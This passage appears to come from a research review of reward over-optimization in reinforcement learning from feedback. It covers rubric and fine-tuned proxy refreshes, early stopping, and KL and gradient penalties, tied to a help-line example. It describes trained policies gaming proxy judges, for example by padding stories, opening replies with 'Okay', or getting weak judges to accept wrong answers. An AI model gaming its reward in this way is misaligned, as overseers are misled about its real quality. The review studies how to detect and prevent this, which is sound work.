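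Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge on 200 held-out problems, where each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The largest average gain at any check was 3.7 points, so the results rule out a large improvement but not a small one. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points on a set of 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6).

### Short stories and research plans

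Ye and Benton tested the whole cycle on two tasks that no program can score. In the first, the language model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories on given topics. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Stronger models replaced the expert: Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each text and scored it from 0 to 100. The proxy started as the same model as the policy and used the expert's grading instructions.

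The main measure was the share of the possible gain that each method recovered:

share recovered = (score after proxy training − starting score) / (score after expert training − starting score)

Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, and these gains count as 100%. Ye and Benton stopped those runs by hand when the outputs became repetitive, so 100% is a practical ceiling rather than a theoretical one. The table also shows how many times fewer expert samples each method used than direct training.

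| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not improved | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through its prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer samples | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more samples | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The first row already includes early stopping. Ye and Benton had the expert check the policy every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before its score fell. Stopping at that point gained about 3 points on stories and 7 on plans.

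To update the prompt, they gave the expert model ten texts with both graders' assessments, and it wrote a rubric to bring the proxy's grading closer to its own. They repeated this 10 or 20 times and kept the three rubrics whose scores agreed best with the expert's on 800 to 960 other texts. The policy then trained for 50 steps, and the expert scored 100 new texts. If the average score had fallen by more than one standard deviation, they generated new rubrics. Otherwise, training continued.

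Each rubric needed only ten expert samples, so most of the labels went to choosing among rubrics and checking the policy. Updating the rubrics a second or third time added little. On research plans, the method did no better than the original prompt with early stopping. Showing the proxy a fixed set of graded examples instead of a rubric was even less effective, but giving it different examples for each story topic also recovered about 35%.

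Checks of 100 scores are good enough to catch sudden collapses, such as when the stories grew very long and switched languages, but are less reliable for gradual declines. If the one-standard-deviation rule refers to the uncertainty of the difference between two checks, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the rule detects a 2-point fall about two times in three. It also gives a false alarm on about one check in six. That false-alarm rate may be acceptable, because Ye and Benton found over-optimization difficult to reverse.

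Fine-tuning changes the proxy's parameters so that it imitates the expert's complete assessments. For stories, the lightest schedule used 3,000 expert assessments at the start and 1,500 more every 500 steps. The heaviest used 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more every 800 steps. For plans, 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more every 250 steps were enough to recover the full gain. These proxies were robust enough to be updated on a fixed schedule, without checks for over-optimization. Training Qwen3-8B on only a few assessments made its grading worse, so a company with 200 scores could not use a smaller version of this method.

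To find out whether the later assessments mattered, Ye and Benton also restarted the story-writing policy's training with each successive proxy. The proxy trained only on the original model's stories could not recover the full gain. The second and third proxies could, although all of them agreed about equally well with the expert on texts similar to the original model's. The later proxies had learned from more assessments, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of fresh labels from that of having more labels.

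### Why written feedback helped more than scores

A proxy trained to predict only the expert's scores became over-optimized within 200 steps after every update, even with the largest amount of data. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but further training soon destroyed that agreement.

A likely reason is that many different rules can explain the same scores. If long stories happened to score well in the sample, a reward model could learn to reward length, and the policy would then write longer stories. A critique can give the reason a story lost points, such as an ending that contradicts its opening. When Ye and Benton gave the proxy only the critiques and trained it on assessments it had written with the help of those critiques, it did as well as when it also had the scores.

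However, the comparison changes two things at once. The score-only proxy produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment before grading. Part of their advantage may come from this reasoning step rather than from the extra information in the expert's feedback.

### Choosing samples and predicting success

Ye and Benton tried to choose more informative texts for the rubrics and examples. One rule picked the texts whose grades from the proxy varied most across ten attempts. Another picked the texts where the proxy and the expert disagreed most about how the text compared with others on the same task. Neither rule improved the proxy's agreement with the expert more than choosing texts at random.

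Variable grades show that a grader is inconsistent, but they don't reveal mistakes the grader makes consistently. The disagreement rule finds those mistakes, but only after the expert has scored the whole pool. In both cases the proxy then learned from only five or ten texts. Two prompts made from the same texts differed more than the selection rules did on average.

Selection helped in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), where it applied to every label in a long training run. The reward model included 100 small networks that started from different random parameters. For each question, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the program requested a preference between the two answers on which the networks disagreed most. This kind of disagreement is more likely to reflect missing data, which a label can supply.

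Ye and Benton calculated the correlation between a proxy's and the expert's scores for answers to the same prompt, then averaged it over prompts. This average partly predicted how useful the proxy would be. By the covariance rule for small changes in a policy, a positive correlation should mean that the next step of training raises the expert's score.

Among proxies made in the same way, those with a higher correlation usually led to better policies. But the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was positive, and estimates based on this reasoning predicted gains even when the score was falling. These estimates describe small, smooth changes, while rambling or incoherent text can suddenly ruin a score. Measuring the correlation well also took about 1,000 expert samples, more than checking the average score required.

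### What a model in the expert's place leaves untested

The expert model, Opus, both supplied the feedback and judged the results, so if the policy learned to exploit a weakness in Opus, the experiment counted that as an improvement. Opus can also write thousands of long critiques. If each assessment took a person an hour, just the first 3,000 would take about a year and a half of full-time work.

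The experiment included some noise, since Opus's grades for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points. Human experts also differ in what they value, and their standards may drift between rounds. A company would then mistake a stricter expert for a worse policy. It can guard against this by mixing old calls into each new batch without telling the expert which ones are old. If the expert's grades were as noisy as Opus's, at about 4.5 points, rescoring 50 old calls would reveal a drift of about 2.5 points four times in five.

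*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) went further and compared its stand-ins, three frontier models, with human graders. The models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 when checked against medical and scientific graders, on a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to the criteria an answer meets and those it fails. Human graders agree with one another about as well on similar tests. These models may still not agree with people as well when they grade a policy trained to get high scores from them. Ye and Benton's results also come from only two tasks, with one or two training runs per method.

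### Other experiments with refreshed reward models

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) provide the clearest evidence that freshness itself matters. They trained a small language model in four rounds, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. In each round, the larger model gave preferences between the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. A reward model trained only on the newest batch gave much better results in the fourth round than in the first, although both rounds used the same amount of data.

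Pooling the batches from all rounds worked better still, and it also beat drawing a constant-size sample from them. The company should therefore keep its old labels for training the reward model. They still contain examples of mistakes the policy might make again, although they can't be used to measure how good the current policy is.

The gains became small after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from the previous round's version became over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered. Averaging the old and new policies' parameters helped, but did not fix the worst runs. This fits Ye and Benton's experience and is a reason to save earlier versions, so that the company doesn't have to repair a damaged policy if it detects the problem late.

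More frequent updates can save many labels. Asghari and colleagues compared collecting all preferences from the original policy with updating the reward model and the policy after every 64 preferences. With these updates and the selection rule described above, training on fewer than 20,000 preferences matched the result of training on 200,000 collected in advance. They also project a thousandfold saving at a million preferences, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

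Fresh labels account for only part of the tenfold saving. The frequent-update method also trained on the best and worst of the 16 answers to each question, and it added a small positive constant to every training signal. Without that constant, performance eventually collapsed despite the fresh labels. Going back to an earlier version or training more slowly prevented the collapse but gave weaker results. A reward model supplied all the preferences and judged the final policies, so this experiment is also limited by having no human judges.

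Retraining once on known mistakes may not be enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reply to patients in counselling. When they trained it on the reward model alone, about 60% of its replies eventually began with "Okay", while its score on an outside benchmark rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. They added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's data to discourage this and other habits. The policy then raised its reward in mostly different ways, and the benchmark score again rose and fell. The retrained reward model's test accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before.

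No person judged those 15,000 pairs. The preferred replies were those the old reward model scored highly and that showed none of the listed habits, so any unlisted errors in the old model could pass into the new one. The experiment shows the weakness of a single repair, but it doesn't test repeated rounds of new human scores.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with continual small repairs. Every five steps, a language model read 32 replies and listed undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to reward. A second model checked each new reply for the listed habits, and each one found lowered the reward by half a point. The benchmark score averaged 3.84 late in training, above the best version from training on the reward model alone. Two other judges also preferred this method. It needs no new true scores during training, but it can catch only habits that a language model recognizes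 as faults.

### How often to refresh

No fixed number of steps between renewals suits every proxy. In Wang's experiments, the judges' errors began to spread well before a check every 50 steps could have revealed them. The share of wrong answers that a judge accepted typically took 13 to 49 steps to rise 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%. With the weakest judge from the OLMo family, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% by step 150, while the judge came to accept nearly all of the model's answers.

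Measuring how far the policy has moved doesn't give a universal threshold either. One combination reached that point at a KL divergence of about 5 to 7, and another at about 14 to 16. The company should therefore start with small changes between checks and lengthen the interval only if the true score keeps rising. Between full checks, it can watch for easily measured warning signs, such as a sudden increase in call length or one phrase appearing in most calls. These can prompt an early check, but their absence doesn't show that the policy is safe.

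Another way to save labels is to reweight the old ones to match the current policy's output, as DB-DPO does. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained the reward model this way after each stage of training. When a language model was trained to summarize posts, its summaries beat the reference summaries 63% of the time with standard training and 74% after three stages of this method, with no new labels.

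Reweighting probably explains only a small part of that gain. The weights can be enormous, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A weight of 17,000 then becomes about 1.01, which leaves the old data almost unchanged. At each stage, they also penalized departure from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate test with one run per method, this change alone raised the win rate from 60% to 68%, while the full method reached 72%.

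### Refreshing, stopping early and penalizing change

Early stopping needs true scores only to check the policy, but it can't improve the policy beyond the point where the proxy fails. A penalty for departing from the starting policy slows the approach to that point. The penalty's usefulness depends on how good the proxy is.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared several safeguards on school mathematics. The table shows the trained models' accuracy, first with a language model as judge and then with a program that checked the answers.

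| Model and reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, model as judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, model as judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, program | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

The KL penalty helped a lot when the larger model trained on an unreliable judge, but it lowered accuracy when the reward was reliable. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found a similar drawback in a setting where training was already making reward hacking rarer. A strong KL penalty removed that benefit and reduced accuracy from 98% to 82%. Staying close to the starting policy helps only if that policy behaves better than the one training would otherwise produce.

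The gradient penalty discourages policies whose proxy reward would change sharply with a small change in parameters. The idea is that exploits often lie on narrow peaks of the proxy reward. The penalty wouldn't protect against a mistake that raises the proxy reward over a broad range of behaviour. For example, the ratings might be higher for any script with more apologies.

Penalties and early stopping also work together. On a chatbot task where every method used early stopping, a 3-billion-parameter model won 44% of comparisons without a penalty, 53% with the KL penalty and 59% with the gradient penalty. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty, and a company would need true scores to do the same.

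None of these penalty tests included a reward model updated with new labels. The closest comparison comes from Asghari and colleagues. Their method that collected all labels in advance also kept the best of about 20 saved versions, but still needed ten times as many preferences as the method with frequent updates and selection. The tenfold difference doesn't count the roughly 20,000 further judgments on test questions used to choose among the saved versions.

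For the help line, the choice depends on how many more calls the expert can score. With about 350 new scores, the company can check one new version properly, so it should train once, with a strong penalty, and keep the old policy unless the check shows an improvement. Retraining the reward model regularly is realistic only with several thousand scores. Even then, the company has to reserve some of each batch's scores for a random sample of calls to check whether the policy has improved.
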